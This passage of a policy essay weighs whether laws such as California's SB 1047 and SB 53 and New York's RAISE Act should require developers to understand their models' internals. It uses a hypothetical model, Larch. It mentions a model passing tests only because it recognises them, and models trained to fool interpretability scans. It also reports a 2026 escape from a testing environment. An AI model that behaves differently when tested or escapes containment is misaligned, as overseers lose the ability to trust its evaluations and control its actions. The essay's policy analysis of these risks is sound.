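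"Reasonable assurance" and "reasonable care" would have treated Tern's ignorance differently. Reasonable assurance would have required Tern to have good grounds for believing that Larch was safe enough, while reasonable care would only have required it to act as a careful company would, even if serious doubts remained. Under the bill that the California Legislature passed in late August, a court could consider whether Tern's precautions were worse than those of companies with comparably powerful models. This comparison would not count against Tern if no company could explain its models, but Tern might look careless if other companies routinely examined activations before release and it did not. The reasonable care standard could therefore have come to require some work on internals without an amendment.

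In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the bill's supporters began explaining the new wording by acknowledging that models can behave in unexpected ways. Presumably they thought it unfair to hold developers to assurances about behavior they could not foresee. Hubinger would treat this unpredictability as a reason to demand more evidence before release.

The final bill was stricter than the first draft in other ways. Its ban covered catastrophes that a model caused by itself, and it applied to use inside the company as well as release, except for training and reasonable evaluation. Developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. A first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat could have cost up to 10% of the price of the computing power used in training. If Tern had spent $300 million on computing power for Larch, the maximum penalty would have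 been $30 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in The Hill, he wrote that the bill "could give the public a false sense of security" by concentrating on the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so, and that the bill might hold back useful innovation. He also criticised the bill for not considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and asked for rules based on evidence of how AI was developing.

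Newsom's objection that SB 1047 overlooked small models was reasonable. The bill would have let a state agency update the computing threshold every year from 2027, but it kept the minimum training cost of $100 million, so a cheap but dangerous model would have remained exempt. However, a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also starts at 10^26 operations. If the size threshold had been his decisive objection, he should have objected to SB 53 too. The clearest difference between the two bills is that SB 53 does not prohibit the release of any model. This suggests that SB 1047's binding standard for release was a large part of why he vetoed it, though he did not say so.

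In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback for responsible AI development. Senator Scott Wiener had already answered the objection about innovation when the bill passed. In his office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, he called the bill a "light touch" measure and argued that innovation and safety can go together.

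Newsom demanded evidence, but some risks may become clear only when it is too late to prevent them. In a later analysis, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a warning that early rules based on limited evidence might prove useless, but that waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared if capabilities suddenly improved.

### What New York removed

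The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also included a safety standard, a ban on unreasonably risky deployment. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

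Hochul's stated reason was to build on California's law and create a common benchmark for the two states while Congress failed to act. Companies benefit from having one set of rules, but New York could have adopted California's reporting duties and kept its own ban on unreasonably dangerous releases. The wish for a common benchmark therefore explains the laws' similarity better than their lack of a safety standard.

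Majorities in both legislatures were therefore willing to prohibit the release of some models, although the standards failed when the bills reached the governors. But either bill would have let developers rely on behavioural tests, so the votes do not show that legislators would have supported requiring developers to explain a model's internals.

### The lack of an accepted test

Amodei gave the most direct argument against such a duty in his April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He hoped researchers would develop an "MRI for AI", a scan of a model's internals that reliably finds problems such as a tendency to deceive. But he thought it made no sense to require companies to perform one yet, because "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do".

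The candidate tests described earlier show that he was right about the science, but it is less clear that legislators acted for that reason. The closest argument in the debate over SB 1047 came from Meta vice president Rob Sherman. In a letter that the European Audiovisual Observatory quotes, he told legislators that the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist". His objection would apply even more strongly to a requirement to explain a model's internals, which is much harder to meet than the one he was objecting to.

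Supporters can reply that laws often help create the standards they need. SB 1047 would have directed developers to consider guidance from federal standards bodies, and that guidance could have improved over time. Regulators can also ask for information about a new method before anyone can grade the results. Amodei wanted companies to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release. A disclosure rule like this would need no pass mark, and a company that did no such work could report that.

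SB 53's list of ten subjects that developers must address leaves out interpretability, although Anthropic had suggested transparency rules to California and later supported the law. The lack of an accepted test of understanding cannot explain that omission. Legislators may have wanted to avoid naming any technique, or they may not have thought interpretability important enough to include.

Naming a technique in law carries a risk. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei writes that when Anthropic set itself fixed safety requirements for future models, rules that turned out to matter very little could take up 95% of its compliance work, while some of the biggest risks were not covered. Amending a law is much harder than revising a company policy. Hubinger proposes leaving the choice of method to the developer. A legislature could also let a regulator update the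 tests.

Requiring a scan could also make it less reliable. Amodei compares interpretability to a hidden exam, which is useful only if training does not prepare the model for it. He warns against training models directly to produce good readings. Even repeatedly using the results to adjust training gradually leaks information about the exam. If a regulator let Tern resubmit Larch after each failed scan, Tern would eventually learn what the scan detects. A legislature could limit the number of attempts, but then one false alarm might keep a safe model off the market.

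### The fear of stopping frontier development

A strict understanding requirement would stop companies from releasing new frontier models, since nobody can meet it. Some proponents, such as Wasil, accept this.

California's legislators were much more cautious. The June 2024 staff analysis assured them SB 1047 would not create a licensing regime or ban models above a certain size, and would prohibit use "only in extreme cases". The bill's defenders evidently thought that even the appearance of a general ban would lose votes. This evidence is indirect, but it makes fear of stopping development one of the more convincing explanations for why nobody added a stricter duty.

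Supporters could answer with Turner's compromise, a generous tolerance that tightens over time. This would avoid an immediate ban, but the companies would have a strong reason to oppose each tightening.

### Lobbying and open models

*California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reports that SB 1047 drew intense lobbying because it could have become a de facto national standard. Opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress. Lobbying clearly affected the text, since Wiener accepted changes that Anthropic had suggested. Its effect on the veto is harder to establish, because the bill had passed despite the opposition and Newsom may have agreed with the critics on the merits.

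Supporters of the bill answered that its duties were modest. Committee staff wrote that the risk assessments broadly matched what leading companies already claimed to do. They also quoted current and former AI company employees, who warned that the companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Both points are fair, but the first would not support requiring developers to understand their models, because no company claims to understand its models well enough to comply.

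The most specific criticism concerned open models, whose weights anyone can download. Sherman argued that the bill would endanger the open models that startups and small businesses rely on. Critics worried, for example, that a developer would have to be able to shut down every copy of its model. The final bill limited this duty to copies the developer controlled. It also imposed no duties on anyone who adapted an open model unless they spent more than $10 million on computing power for fine-tuning.

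The bill's supporters added, in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, that a developer could publish any model's weights after testing the model and reasonably concluding that it lacked highly hazardous capabilities. This reply suits a rule about capability better than a rule about understanding, because an explanation of Larch's refusals would lose its value once someone had trained them away. Critics of SB 1047 may have exaggerated its effect on open models, but an understanding requirement that also covered modified copies could make it impossible to publish a capable model's weights.

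### Rivals and concentrated power

Governments may also fear that a country with strict rules will fall behind its rivals. Amodei expects that if the United States and China reach very powerful AI at the same time, competition between them will make any slowdown "essentially impossible". This fear probably matters more to the federal government than to California's. Newsom's concern about innovation is related, but he did not base his veto on competition with China.

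Amodei's answer is to restrict China's access to advanced chips. He argued in 2025 that with a lead of one or two years, democracies could spend part of it making interpretability work before building the most powerful systems. The plan depends on governments being willing to give up some of that lead. Amodei doubts that even companies within democracies would slow down, given how much money is at stake.

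Another concern is that strict rules would concentrate power. Ball fears that a ban with an exception for an approved project would give that project a monopoly. An understanding requirement could have a similar but milder effect, because only a few companies have large interpretability teams. A regulator with broad discretion could also approve its political allies and block their competitors.

SB 1047's supporters tried to protect smaller companies with the $100 million minimum and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and startups. Published standards and appeals to the courts could limit favouritism. These measures would reduce the problem, but a test that requires scarce experts would still favour the companies that employ them. Anthropic has invested heavily in interpretability and might find such a test easier to pass than its rivals. This makes Amodei's 2025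 opposition to a mandate somewhat more credible, though the mandate would have constrained his company too.

### How Amodei's position changed

Between his two essays, Amodei became much more willing to regulate AI, but he did not ask for evidence about model internals. In April 2025 he wanted "light-touch" rules that would encourage interpretability research and make companies disclose their safety practices. He also called it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant" of how very powerful systems work, and thought such systems could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

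By June 2026 he thought disclosure was no longer enough. He wanted an independent organisation to test every model above a computing threshold for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He thought the government should have the power to block a model's release if the tests showed unacceptable risks. He proposed limiting this power to those four risks and adding safeguards against political favouritism.

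Amodei attributes the change to better evidence of danger. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so early laws could easily have created useless paperwork and missed the real problems. He thinks Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has since shown conclusively that frontier models pose serious cybersecurity risks. Because this evidence is about what models can do, it supports testing their capabilities more directly than examining their internals.

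In his 2026 essay, Amodei says companies must protect model weights from theft, but he does not ask developers to explain a model or require examiners to study its activations. An examiner testing for loss of control could choose to do so. But if the examiner looked only at outputs, and Larch behaved well only because it recognised the test, the government might find no reason to block Larch.

Amodei does not explain the omission, but his earlier forecast suggests one possible reason. In 2025 he bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within 5 to 10 years. In 2026 he expected that very powerful AI would probably arrive within a year or two if current trends continued. On those estimates, a law requiring a reliable scan before release would block the most powerful models for years. Anthropic had a more ambitious goal of using interpretability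 to detect most model problems by 2027, but a company's research goal is a weak basis for a legal deadline.

However, he writes that governments may need "more aggressive regulatory measures" if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. These could include requiring developers to show that they understand their models' internals, although he does not propose this.

### Paying for research instead

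Governments can also pay researchers to develop the tools that a mandate would need. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, working with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The plan's rationale was that people cannot safely use AI in defence and other areas where lives are at stake if they cannot predict what it will do.

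The plan treats poor understanding as a problem but does not require developers to solve it. Funding is much easier to accept than a mandate because it delays no product and requires no agreement on a test. Better tools would also help companies sell AI to banks, hospitals and the military. Amodei wants more academics to join the field and points out that they can study many parts of interpretability without huge computing power.

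Funding research cannot keep a dangerous model off the market. Academics also need access to frontier models to test their methods on them, and companies can refuse to provide it. SB 1047's public computing cluster would have helped with the cost of computing, but researchers using it would still have been limited to open models. If Amodei's dates are roughly right, the research may finish several years after the models it was meant to make safe arrive.

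Legislators could fund the research now and also pass a duty to explain dangerous behaviours that takes effect only when a public body has validated a test on both natural and planted flaws. Companies would have warning, and nobody would have to choose a test too early. But companies might withhold their models and expertise to delay the validation, so the law would also have to give the public body access to frontier models.

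Interpretability research might also make legislators more willing to regulate. Amodei thinks it is the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence that models are dangerous. If he is right, legislators who are waiting for clear evidence before regulating have a strong reason to fund this research.

### After the incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that a model had escaped its testing environment, which gave legislators a real failure to respond to. The main American measures that followed, California's two laws on auditors and the FRONTIER Act, did not require developers to explain their models. The confirmation was also not why Amodei began to favour a power to block releases, because he had published his essay the month before.

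The escape's influence on these measures is hard to judge, since legislators had been working on outside verification before it happened. But an escape is an obvious argument for better containment and faster emergency powers, because officials can see that a barrier failed without knowing why the model tried to get past it.

Legislators could naturally have responded by adopting Hubinger's suggestion that companies explain exactly why each failure occurred. This would require no general theory of how a model works and would apply only to a company whose model had already caused trouble. The closest existing duty is the root cause analysis in the EU's code, which a company can complete without examining the model's internals.
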